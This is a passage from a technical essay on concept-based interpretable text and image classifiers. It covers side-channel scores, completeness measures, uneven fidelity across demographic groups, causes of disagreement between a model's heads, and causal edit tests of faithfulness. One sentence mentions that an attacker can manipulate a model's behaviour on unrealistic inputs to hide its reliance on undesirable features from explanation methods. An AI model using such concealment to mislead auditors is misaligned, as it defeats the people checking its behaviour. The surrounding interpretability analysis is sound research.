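SIS compares a model with a copy whose side channel has been altered. The weights are the same in both, so any change in the label must result from that alteration. A comparison of two separately trained heads has no such control. CLMN's heads might disagree because the text contains something the concepts miss, because the rule formula treats polarity and relevance oddly, or because training left one head worse than the other.

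The two measures can therefore give very different results. Suppose CLMN's direct head ignored the concept embeddings and used only the text, while the concept head happened to give the same label on every review. The agreement rate would be 100 per cent. To find the direct head's SIS, one would replace the encoded text with a fixed value. One would also fix both embeddings for each concept, because Debot and Marra classify these as side-channel content, and let only the predicted concept probabilities vary. The direct head would then receive none of the information it used, so it would give every review the same label.

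Even so, its SIS would not be zero. It would be 60 per cent if that constant label were "positive" and the direct head normally labels 60 per cent of reviews positive. A score should therefore be compared with the label frequencies, since a model that does not use its concepts can still score well on data where one label dominates.

Debot and Marra tested four published designs, including concept embedding models and the Deep Concept Reasoner, and added a simple linear one. They used CelebA, which contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities annotated with attributes such as blond hair, and a dataset in which the model must add two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS scores, meaning that many of their labels changed when the side channel was removed. This was true even of models that could have added the digits from the concepts alone. Training for accuracy evidently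 did not favor the concepts over the side channel when both led to the right answer. Debot and Marra then raised the scores by penalizing side-channel use during training.

These low scores are good evidence that published designs rely on their side channels, but the exact scores depend partly on the procedure. For models trained only for accuracy, Debot and Marra replaced each embedding with the average over the training data. An average of thousands of embeddings may not resemble any of them, so some labels may have changed because the predictor received an unfamiliar input. The models trained with the penalty learned their own replacement value and could adapt to it. Both datasets consist of images, so the experiments don't show how text classifiers would score.

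A design can also guarantee a perfect score. A strict bottleneck always has an SIS of 100 per cent because it has no side channel to replace, however badly it detects its concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, a language model whose internal state is the sum of contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown ones, and a residual that holds whatever is left over. Removing the residual raised the measured concept contribution to its maximum of 1.0, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The paper calls the perfect figure "true by construction, not a sign of a better decomposition", and its final design keeps the residual.

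### How precise the estimate is

Researchers estimate SIS on a test set, so it comes with sampling error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average over *n* independent inputs can miss the true value by a margin of ε or more:

probability of such a miss ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) for 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 inputs, this is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A measured score of 60 per cent therefore has an interval from 55.7 to 64.3 per cent.

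Debot and Marra give a range of 58 to 62 per cent for this example, which is too narrow. With a margin of 0.02 and 1,000 inputs, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.90, so the inequality guarantees only about 10 per cent confidence. A two-point margin at 95 per cent confidence requires about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation, less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality, still gives a margin of three points either side. The error doesn't affect the definition of the score or the experiments, but anyone who copies the example will overstate how precisely they know their model's score.

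The same formula applies to the agreement rate between two heads. For the 10,000 invented reviews, the margin is about 1.4 points, so a measured rate of 75 per cent would be enough to show that the heads agree on most inputs.

### How much the concepts could explain

A low agreement rate leaves open whether a better concept head could do the job with the same concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a completeness score that bears on this:

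*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the full input give together. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, so the label has one bit of uncertainty. If knowing the four restaurant concepts removes 0.6 bits of it, and knowing both the concepts and the text removes 0.8 bits, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the text adds no information about the label once the concepts are known.

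Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a model that has a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no features. They train a small extra network to predict the content of the side channel from the concepts. They compare the probability the model assigns to the correct labels when the side channel receives its real content and when it receives the prediction. If the probabilities are the same, the estimated score is 1. A poorly trained model understates both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

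Havasi and colleagues tested the completeness score on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where the label is a warning score from 0 to 15 and the 22 concepts are findings such as "severe fever". The concepts come from five vital signs, and completeness rose towards 1 as the researchers trained with concepts from more of these signs. On the bird photographs, completeness reached 1 and stayed there as they added concepts, although the additions helped a classifier that received the true values to identify more species. They explain that some concepts, such as the colour of a belly that faces away from the camera, help to identify the bird but are not visible in the photograph. The score therefore compares the concepts with what the input contains, which may not be enough to determine the label.

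An earlier completeness score by Yeh and colleagues (2020) used accuracy instead of information. Havasi and colleagues object that a good score does not imply that the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the label.

Havasi and colleagues also present their completeness score as a way to see how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra reject this use with a convincing counterexample. It applies their weighted-sum model described earlier, in which one side-channel number alone determines the label, to a task where the concepts would have been enough. Completeness is 1 because anything in that number could also be worked out from the concepts, even though the model uses none of them. Fixing the number would give every input the same label, so the SIS would fall to the share of inputs that already had that label.

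Debot and Marra make the same point about the Deep Concept Reasoner. When five concepts are all true, the model might generate the rule "the label is true if all five are true". Shorter rules that mention only one or two of the concepts would give the same answer, and so would a rule that says "true" whatever the concepts are. In the last case, the network that generates the rule has already determined the label. Completeness would be high for all of these rules, because the network could have derived each one from information in the concepts. Debot and Marra also object that people find a ratio of information quantities harder to interpret than a share of unchanged labels, which is a fair but smaller complaint.

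The completeness score is better for judging a list of concepts than for judging a trained model. For CLMN, a high score would suggest that a better concept head could close much of the accuracy gap without new concepts. It would not show how often the current heads agree.

### Differences between groups

Even a precise agreement rate is an average, so it can hide disagreements that affect some of the people a classifier serves more than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this for surrogates in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They use "fidelity" for how closely a surrogate reproduces the original model's outputs. When they measure fidelity by accuracy, it is the agreement rate between the two models.

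They used four datasets with information about sex or race and explained the same classifiers in several ways. LIME fits a separate linear model around each prediction. A generalised additive model covers the whole dataset with a sum of functions, mostly of one feature each, and a small decision tree does so with a few yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the classifiers were neural networks.

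| What the classifier predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex (2) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Student passes the bar exam | Race (5) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The large differences are mostly in one dataset, and most of the other differences are around one percentage point. The average would not have shown which dataset had the problem. Overall fidelity was above 85 per cent in the LIME experiments. If it was 90 per cent for the bar exam, the explanations matched the classifier for only about 69 per cent of the worst-served racial group.

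The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. With LIME, the income classifier's explanations were 20.6 points less faithful for one sex than for the other, and 6.9 points less faithful for that sex than the average, so that sex made up about two-thirds of the people in the data.

A fourth method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the input features. It showed no differences between groups when it could use every feature, because its explanations then reproduce the classifier's output by construction. Differences appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features. People often impose such limits to keep explanations short, so explanations that are easier to read may also match the classifier less evenly across groups.

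Uneven agreement can make a classifier look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender's direct head approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another, while its concept head would approve 55 and 50 per cent. An auditor who read the derivations would find a difference of 5 points between the groups, but their actual approval rates differ by 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in this difference from the classifier to the explanation always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the explanation's output minus the classifier's. In the example, the average errors are −5 and +10 points, which differ by the missing 15.

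They also tried to reduce the differences. Giving each group equal weight when they trained the decision trees did not help consistently, and in one case made the difference much larger. When the classifier was a neural network, retraining LIME's linear models with more weight on the examples those models had got wrong reduced the differences on three of the four datasets, but differences of one or two points remained.

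Unlike these surrogates, CLMN's concept head is not trained on the outputs it is supposed to explain, so there is no reason to expect its agreement with the direct head to be more even across groups. For restaurant reviews, the groups might be short and long texts, or fluent and less fluent writers. Checking agreement within each group requires enough reviews from that group. By Hoeffding's inequality, an agreement rate measured on 100 reviews has a margin of error of about ±13.6 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most of the differences in the table.

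## Why some labels cannot be derived from the concepts

When the two heads disagree, the label derived from the concepts differs from the official one. Yang takes the accuracy gap as a sign that the concepts cannot fully explain some labels. That could cause a disagreement, but so could at least four other problems, which would look the same to a user and need different fixes.

### Five causes of a disagreement

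A needed concept may be missing, like the harbour view in the earlier pair of reviews. The direct head can use the sentence about the view, but no rule over food, service, noise and price can label both reviews correctly.

The model may also assign the wrong value to a concept it has. "You could hear a pin drop, even on a Saturday" praises a quiet room, but a model that has rarely seen the idiom might give noise a value of −1. The concept head then uses this wrong value, when the correct one might have led to the right label. Such errors are likely to be common in CLMN. With BERT, it gets 85.85 per cent of concept values right, so if its errors were independent, four concepts would all be right in only 54 per cent of reviews.

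Sometimes the concepts are sufficient and correctly detected, but the concept head's rule language (the set of formulas it can express) is too weak to derive the label from them. Suppose the diners in one town like restaurants that are loud and cheap or quiet and expensive, and dislike those that are loud and expensive or quiet and cheap. Noise and price together determine the label, but no weighted sum of the two can compute it.

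The label itself may be noisy or ambiguous. In CEBaB, for example, crowdworkers disagreed on the rating for the "extremely loud" restaurant. If one head outputs one star and the other outputs two, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that either head failed to use information in the text.

The direct head may instead be wrong. If it relies on the phrase "for the price", it labels "More than we could eat for the price" negative, while the concept head correctly outputs "positive". Telling the user that the concepts cannot explain the official label would then lead them to distrust the better answer.

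The claim that the concepts cannot explain the correct label is justified only when a concept is missing. In the invented set of 10,000 reviews, the heads disagreed on 2,500, and only the concept head was right on 535 of those. A system that reported every disagreement as a limit of the concepts would be wrong about at least those 535.

### Incompleteness and label noise

Let *Y* be the label, *X* the input and *C* the true values of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete when *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is close to zero. The set is therefore incomplete when

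*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0,

which means that the text still carries information about the label after one knows every concept. Because *C* stands for the true values, a misdetected concept does not make the set incomplete. Nor does a weak rule language, since the definition does not mention any particular formula.

It is easy to confuse this quantity with *H*(*Y* | *C*), the uncertainty that remains about the label once the concepts are known. The two are related by

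*H*(*Y* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*).

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains given both the concepts and the full text. In the earlier example, the label had one bit of uncertainty and the concepts removed 0.6 bits, so *H*(*Y* | *C*) is 0.4 bits. Adding the text removed another 0.2 bits, which is the information in the text that the concepts leave out. No concept detectable in the text could remove the remaining 0.2 bits.

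Label noise alone can make *H*(*Y* | *C*) positive. Suppose four concepts fully determine whether a review is positive, but annotators record the opposite label for one review in five, at random. *H*(*Y* | *C*) is then 0.72 bits, while *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is zero because the text contains no information about which labels are wrong. Adding more concepts would therefore not reduce the 0.72 bits.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, correctly say that incompleteness implies *H*(*Y* | *C*) > 0. The converse holds only if, as they also assume, the known and unknown concepts together fix the label and an ideal model could infer all of them from the input. The last term of the equation is then zero and the two quantities are equal. This assumption suits clear photographs of birds, where each bird belongs to one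 species, better than restaurant ratings that careful readers disagree about.

Both quantities are averages, so a positive *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) shows that the concepts are insufficient for some reviews but doesn't identify which ones. Even though the list omits the harbour view, the four concepts may still determine the label of a review that praises all of them. To claim that they cannot determine a particular review's label, one needs evidence that the correct labels of other reviews with the same concept values differ, and that something in the text predicts the difference.

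### When the rule language is too weak

In the town with particular diners, let *c*₁ be 1 for a loud room and 0 for a quiet one, and let *c*₂ be 1 for expensive and 0 for cheap. The label is positive when exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive or). A linear concept head outputs "positive" when *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *b* is above zero, so its weights would have to meet four conditions.

| Room | Correct label | Condition |
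|---|---|---|
| Quiet, cheap | Negative | *b* ≤ 0 |
| Loud, cheap | Positive | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| Quiet, expensive | Positive | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| Loud, expensive | Negative | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions for positive labels gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the two for negative labels gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, even though the concepts completely determine the label.

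Debot and Marra use the exclusive-or function to show that a side channel can make up for a weak formula as well as for missing information. A neural network can compute "loud and not expensive" and "expensive and not loud" and pass them through the side channel as two extra numbers. The linear layer then only has to add them. Accuracy would collapse if someone removed the side channel, but that would not mean the concept list had left something out.

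CLMN's rule formula has the same weakness if each embedding carries information only about its own concept. The score for a class is the lowest of several terms, one per concept. If the lowest term across both classes and all four rooms is the one for "loud" in the score for "positive", then "positive" gets that lowest value in the loud, cheap room, where it should win. "Negative" cannot score lower, so the formula can at best produce a tie in that room. The same argument applies wherever the lowest value falls, because each concept value occurs once with a positive label and once with a negative one.

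Debot and Marra's digit-addition task, MNIST-Addition, tests this kind of failure. The concepts identify the digit in each image, so they are enough to determine the sum. Yet models with only a linear concept head were either very accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Models that applied a neural network to the concepts could reach high accuracy without the side channel, once training penalised its use.

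These models fail because they treat each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no output. For the digits 0 and 1, the output for "is the sum 1?" must be yes for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is the exclusive-or function, which no linear formula can reproduce. The failure also depends on how a model turns scores into a label. A linear classifier that picks the highest of 19 scores could add two digits *a* and *b* perfectly by giving each candidate sum *s* the score 2*s*(*a* + *b*) − *s*², which is highest when *s* equals *a* + *b*.

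The Deep Concept Reasoner is among the models that failed without the side channel. Its high accuracy at digit addition in Barbiero and colleagues' experiments therefore probably depended on the network that generates its rules.

A model may be able to express the right rules and still not learn them in training. The Concept Memory Reasoner keeps a list of learned logic rules and can apply all of them at once, so it could express "0 and 1, or 1 and 0". It still did poorly without its side channel. Debot and Marra then fitted decision trees to the true digits and sums, copied the trees' rules into the model, and let it learn three more. The model reached near-perfect accuracy with almost no reliance on the side channel.

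### A sequence of checks

A developer can separate the five causes by changing one thing at a time and scoring each change against human-checked labels, since the official labels may be wrong.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the concept head the true concept values | It now gives the correct label | The model misdetected a concept |
| Fit a more expressive predictor to the same true values | It beats the concept head on new reviews | The rule language is too weak, or training used it badly |
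| Add candidate concepts | Accuracy on new reviews rises towards that of a good text classifier | A needed concept was missing |
| Inspect the remaining gap label by label | Annotators split over the affected reviews | The label is noisy or ambiguous |
| The same inspection | The concept head is right, and rewording one phrase flips the direct head | The direct head uses a spurious cue |

The first check is simple for a strict bottleneck, but CLMN's concept head receives embeddings, so the check would require fitting a new rule to annotated values. Models can make many errors when detecting concepts. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), every concept-based model made at least 15 concept errors on about half of the bird photographs, which is about as good as guessing because most concepts are absent from any one bird.

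For a short list of concepts, the most expressive predictor is a lookup table. Four concepts with three possible values each give 81 combinations, and the table stores the most common label for each combination. If the sample is large enough to fill the table reliably, no other rule over those concepts can be appreciably more accurate. If a text classifier does better on new reviews, the text holds information that the concepts lack. Otherwise, there is no evidence of a missing concept, and label noise becomes a more likely explanation for the remaining errors. Twenty-two yes-or-no concepts give over four million combinations, so a flexible model has to replace the table.

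Saralajew and colleagues ran the first two checks together on the bird photographs. They gave the concept annotations for each photograph to a logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5 per cent of the birds, whereas widely used concept-based models that start from the photographs exceed 70 per cent. They used no concept detector, and two of the three predictors were far more expressive than a linear rule, so much of the difference must come from the annotations themselves.

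That still leaves two explanations, because badly annotated concepts are hard to tell apart from missing ones. Only one crowdworker annotated each photograph, and some marked features of the body and tail when only the head was visible. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 per cent as the middle of a plausible range for what the concepts support. Yes-or-no annotations also discard differences of degree that a photograph can show.

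Most research on these photographs uses a different set of annotations, in which every bird of a species has the same concept values, decided by majority vote. These match the annotations for individual photographs on about 82 per cent of values. Agreement rises only to 84 per cent when the crowdworkers were certain, so their uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Majority voting marks a leg colour as present even when the legs are out of view, and removes differences between males and females.

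With the majority-vote values, each species has a unique list, so a lookup table would identify every bird. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore describes the 112 concepts as complete by construction. With values for individual photographs, the same concepts supported 37.5 per cent accuracy. So whether a set of concepts is complete depends on both which concepts people chose and how they assigned the values. If annotators marked "food was good" for every five-star review, that concept would predict the rating even for reviews that never mention food.

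Reading the reviews that only the direct head labels correctly can suggest new concepts. Measuring the gap for each label narrows the search. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, a model needs the concept "scales" to classify an animal as a reptile. Without it, the gap should be large for reptiles and may be small for other animals. Likewise, a gap in distinguishing four-star from five-star reviews would suggest a missing concept that separates good restaurants from excellent ones.

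### Accuracy with fewer concepts

The majority-vote concepts are complete, so researchers can make the set incomplete by deleting some of them. A common reduced version keeps 22 concepts from seven of the 28 groups. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists these groups as bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. All 200 species remain, so a strict bottleneck has to tell them apart without concepts for size or wing colour.

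Espinosa Zarlenga trained strict bottlenecks with different numbers of concepts. Accuracy suffered most in the independent bottleneck, whose label predictor learns from the true concept values. With 22 concepts, it identified 47.61 per cent of birds, while a model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.31 per cent. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, scoring 93.90 and 93.65 per cent on a measure where chance is 50, so errors in detecting concepts cannot explain the 26-point difference.

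Even with all 22 concepts corrected by hand, the independent bottleneck was less accurate than the other model was after several corrections. This suggests that the 22 concepts lack some of the information needed to predict the label. However, the independent bottleneck's label predictor is linear, and a more expressive one might recover part of the difference.

Stable accuracy after a concept is removed is weak evidence that the concept was unnecessary, because some models can get the missing information another way. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on random subsets of the 112 concepts, strict bottlenecks lost accuracy, but concept embedding models and models with a side channel lost little. Even a strict bottleneck can stay accurate by leaking extra information through its concept values. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes a toy task where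 jointly trained bottlenecks stayed above 90 per cent accuracy with one of three concepts left out, as long as λ was 0.1 or less.

The choice of predictor can matter more than the number of concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) compares several predictors on the full set of bird concepts. A concept embedding model reached 81.8 per cent accuracy, a version with a linear final step 70.4, and the Deep Concept Reasoner 19.8. The Concept Memory Reasoner reached 0.5 per cent, the same as random guessing among 200 species. All four used the same concepts, so the two lowest scores are not enough to conclude that the concepts are at fault.

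Verghese and colleagues held the number of concepts fixed to study the effect of which concepts were included. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the full list of 312 and scored each set by how much information about the species it left unexplained. They then trained models with side channels on each set. Accuracy averaged about 78 per cent and was only modestly lower for the more incomplete sets.

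The effect of incompleteness was clearer when Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts. In models with ordinary training, supplying all the true concept values increased the average prediction error, and the increase was larger for more incomplete concept sets. They suggest that the label predictor had learned to combine the side channel with the model's own concept values, including the wrong ones, so a correction produced a combination that had not occurred in training. The first check in the sequence is therefore unreliable for a model with a side channel, because a label that stays wrong after a correction may be due to this mismatch rather than a missing concept.

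### What a completeness guarantee covers

Kůr and colleagues study concepts that an algorithm discovers inside a trained model and that people name afterwards if they can. They prove that, under certain conditions, a set of these concepts retains enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. They split the model *f* into *h*, which turns an input into an internal representation, and *g*, which turns that representation into the output. An encoder converts the representation into concepts, and a decoder tries to rebuild the representation from them.

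Three errors follow, each a root mean square over inputs. The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the original representation and the rebuilt one. The fidelity error, FE, is the difference between the model's output and the output of *g* on the rebuilt representation. The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in reproducing the model's output. The theorem states that

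MCE ≤ FE ≤ *L* × RE.

The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying *g* is a function of the concepts, so the best such function can do no worse. The right-hand inequality assumes that *g* is Lipschitz, so a change in the representation changes the output by at most *L* times as much. If *L* is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.05, some function of the concepts reproduces the output to within 0.1 on this measure. If the reconstruction is exact, the completeness error is zero without any assumption about *L*.

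Kůr and colleagues checked the bound on an image classifier with five ways of discovering concepts. It always held, but the actual fidelity error was only about a tenth to a quarter of the limit, depending on the layer. A large reconstruction error therefore does not show that the concepts are incomplete. For example, four restaurant concepts could never reconstruct the full encoding of a review but might still determine its rating.

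The guarantee concerns the model's outputs, whereas *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) concerns the correct labels. If the direct head treats "for the price" as a complaint, concepts that are complete in Kůr and colleagues' sense must retain enough information to reproduce that mistake. The completeness error also allows any function of the concepts, so it would be zero for a model that computes the exclusive or of two concepts, even though no linear concept head could compute it. Kůr and colleagues add that whether the concepts are meaningful to people must be evaluated separately.

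## Whether agreement shows that the derivation is the reason

Suppose two teams build classifiers from the same labelled restaurant reviews and share nothing else. One classifier uses only the reviewers' wording, such as how often "unfortunately" occurs. The other uses only two concepts, food and service. On new reviews, the two classifiers give the same label 95 per cent of the time.

The concept classifier still doesn't explain the wording classifier. They agree because unhappy diners tend to write "unfortunately" and also tend to report bad food or slow service. A sentence such as "Unfortunately we had no room left for the wonderful desserts" makes them disagree, because the wording suggests a complaint but the food was good. Even when both output "negative", it would be false to say that the wording classifier did so because the service was slow, since it has no representation of the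 service.

Even a 100 per cent agreement rate would not change this. But CLMN's two heads have much more in common than these classifiers do, and the reconstructed argument for honesty depends on what they share. The argument is that when the heads agree, the derivation is the reason for the official label.

### What "the reason" could mean

A system that prints a derivation under a label could be making any of three claims:

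- **Matching:** the derivation leads to the same label as the direct head.
- **Prediction:** if the review had been different, the direct head's output would have changed as the derivation implies.
- **Description:** the direct head detects these concepts and combines them in this way.

The agreement rate measures only how often the direct prediction matches the derivation's result. In the thought experiment, the direct prediction fails when someone rewrites a review to describe better service but keeps the word "unfortunately".

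An explanation can also predict a system's outputs accurately without describing how the system produces them. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Each program perfectly predicts the other's output for any new *n*, but neither describes the other's steps.

A restaurant owner who wants to know whether a quieter room would have earned a better label only needs the derivation to predict the label. An auditor who suspects that a classifier penalises clumsy English needs to know what else the direct head uses. Faithfulness, as defined earlier, requires the derivation to describe what the direct head computes. To be called "the reason", a derivation must at least predict the label over a wide range of realistic changes.

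### The case for a common cause

The best defence of CLMN is that its heads share an encoder, receive the same concept embeddings and learn from the same labels. Training also puts a large weight on detecting the concepts, so the encoder has to represent food and noise clearly. The direct head would then be likely to use those concepts to predict a rating. On this view, the derivation doesn't have to cause the official label, only to name its cause correctly, and "the food was good" could be the common cause of both labels.

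This is plausible, but Yang's ablation shows that sharing an encoder and embeddings is not enough to make the heads agree. With the concept loss on and the rule loss off, the direct head reached 69.57 per cent accuracy and the concept head 19.59, so they must have disagreed on at least 49.98 per cent of the reviews. With both losses off, the figures were 68.63 and 8.35 per cent. The concept head's low scores are unsurprising, since nothing had trained it to produce labels. In the full model, much of the agreement must come from training on the same labels, which is also why the two separate classifiers agreed.

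The shared embeddings link the two heads less closely than they seem to, because each head can use different parts of the same list of numbers. Suppose the first number in the "noise" embedding tracks how loud the room was and the second tracks how long the review is. The concept head might depend on the first and the direct head on the second. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings raise accuracy but weaken interpretability because they "lack clear semantics".

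The common-cause defence needs evidence that changing a concept shifts the direct head's output in the same direction and by a similar amount as the concept head's. The direct head's output should also stay roughly constant when the wording changes but the concepts do not. If the defence rests on the shared embeddings in particular, the evidence must also show that the effect passes through them, since the direct head could get the same information from the encoded text.

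### Rewriting the review

The most realistic way to change a concept is to rewrite the review, because both heads then process an ordinary text. CEBaB was designed for this. It contains 1,145 pairs of texts that come from the same original review and differ only in whether the noise was good or bad, and 898 pairs that differ only in whether the food was good or bad. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of the crowdworkers who checked them agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

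Abraham and colleagues define the effect of an edit as the classifier's output on the new text minus its output on the old one. They score an explanation method by how far its predicted effect is from the actual effect. The same idea works for two heads. Let *p*₁ be the direct head's probability for "positive" and *p*₂ the concept head's, and let *x* and *x*′ be the original and edited reviews. Over *n* pairs, the average mismatch is

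(1/*n*) Σ |[*p*₁(*x*′) − *p*₁(*x*)] − [*p*₂(*x*′) − *p*₂(*x*)]|.

In an invented example, the direct head gives a review a 0.30 probability of being positive and the concept head gives it 0.35. Both output "negative". Three separate edits change the probabilities as follows.

| Edit | Change in direct head | Change in concept head | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loud room becomes quiet | +0.45 | +0.40 | 0.05 |
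| Poor value becomes good value, but "for the price" stays | +0.02 | +0.40 | 0.38 |
| "For the price" becomes "given the bill", and no concept changes | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The heads respond similarly to noise, so that part of the derivation passes the test. The direct head barely responds to value for money, but it responds strongly to a phrase that often occurs in complaints about it. A test that changed only concepts would miss the response to the phrase, so the test also needs edits that change only the wording. The average mismatch is 0.26, even though the heads' labels agreed on the original review.

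Existing results suggest that a concept head trained on correct labels could fail this test even if it learned its task well. Abraham and colleagues compared how much each edit changed people's ratings with how much it changed a BERT classifier's ratings. The table gives the average change, in stars, when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
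| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service changed BERT's ratings by nearly half a star more than it changed people's. A concept head that had correctly learned how service affects people's ratings would therefore explain this classifier inaccurately, because it would understate the effect of service on BERT's ratings. The classifier had no concept head, so the numbers may differ for CLMN.

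Abraham and colleagues also found that most explanation methods predicted the effects of edits worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review whose concept values match those of the edited text, runs the classifier on it, and uses the difference from the original output as its prediction. The logistic regression on concept values, the surrogate described earlier, was one of only two methods to match the best result on any measure. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a close connection to the original model may be what matters. A concept head that never receives the direct head's outputs lacks that connection, so it should at least have to beat this baseline.

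Such matched reviews can also replace edits when there is no time to write them. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both human edits and reviews sampled for the desired combination of concepts. Sampling reviews takes less work than writing edits but gives less control, because two diners' reviews usually differ in much more than their opinion of the noise.

### Changing the internal values

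Rewriting can show that the direct head responds to noise, but finding which route the information takes requires changing something inside the model. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) does this in a language model by appending a prompt about one aspect to a CEBaB review and changing the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at the end of the prompt.

CLMN's direct head receives the encoded text and the concept embeddings, so one could run the model on two versions of a review, one describing a loud room and the other a quiet one, and swap these inputs separately. Suppose that switching both inputs from the loud version to the quiet one raises the direct head's probability for "positive" from 0.30 to 0.75. Switching only the concept embeddings raises it to 0.33, while switching only the encoded text raises it to 0.72. The direct head would then be responding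 to the room's noise level almost entirely through the encoded text. The derivation might still predict the direct head's behaviour, but the shared embeddings would not be the reason.

These exchanges pair text that describes a loud room with embeddings for a quiet one, a combination that no real review produces. Abraham and colleagues warn that careless interventions can produce implausible internal states. The direct head may respond to the unusual combination instead of the change in noise. Setting the "noise" probability by hand causes the same problem, and CLMN's training doesn't prepare the direct head for it.

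Deleting a concept by setting its value to zero is riskier still. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust deletion tests. Zero may not mean "absent", so the deletion may leave some of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. The result may also be unlike anything the model has processed, and a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on such inputs. An attacker can even change how a model behaves on these unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features from an explanation method. One could instead average over realistic values of the missing concept, but that takes a lot of computation and requires a good model of which values occur together.

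A control can reduce the problem for CLMN. Besides the "noise" embedding from the edited review, one can insert embeddings from other reviews that also describe a loud room. These create mismatches too, but don't change the concept's value. If the output changes as much with these embeddings as with the one from the edited review, the test has detected the mismatch rather than the effect of the noise concept. An internal result is also more credible when it agrees with the results of rewriting the text.

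Testing one concept at a time can miss a reason that consists of several concepts. With the earlier weights, consider a review that praises the food but complains about service, noise and price. The total is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so the label is "negative". Removing any single complaint leaves the total below zero, which would suggest that none of the complaints mattered. But removing service and noise together raises the total to 0.2, and removing service and price raises it to 0.5, so either pair flips the label.

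Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for these sets in image classifiers. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the label. An abductive explanation is a smallest set whose presence keeps the label the same, whichever other concepts are removed. In the review, service alone is an abductive explanation, and so are noise and price together. For some correctly classified photographs of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the label, which suggests that the classifier relied on the setting.

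Comparing these sets between CLMN's two heads would be a stricter test than comparing labels. With four concepts, there are at most 16 combinations to test per review. The number doubles with each added concept, though Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the label away from the original. They also note that removing a concept in practice may change the strength of others, so the concern about unrealistic internal states remains.

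### Random explanations must score worse

The agreement rate has a more basic weakness, because it depends only on the last line of each derivation. Suppose someone shuffles the derivations among all the reviews that the concept head labels negative. A complaint about noise now appears under a review of a quiet restaurant, and a complaint about price under a review that calls the meal a bargain. Every derivation still ends in "negative", so the agreement rate stays the same, although a measure of faithfulness should fall when the explanations become nonsense.

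Kumar and Ahuja used this requirement to test the measures themselves. They studied methods that discover concepts inside a trained image classifier. Each method represents a concept as a direction in the classifier's internal representation and gives it an importance for each class. Measuring whether such an explanation is faithful requires a surrogate that turns the concepts back into an output, which is then compared with the classifier's output.

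Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the simplest possible surrogate, a weighted sum. If *s*ₖ is the strength of concept *k* in an image and *α*ᵢₖ is its importance for class *i*, the score for that class is

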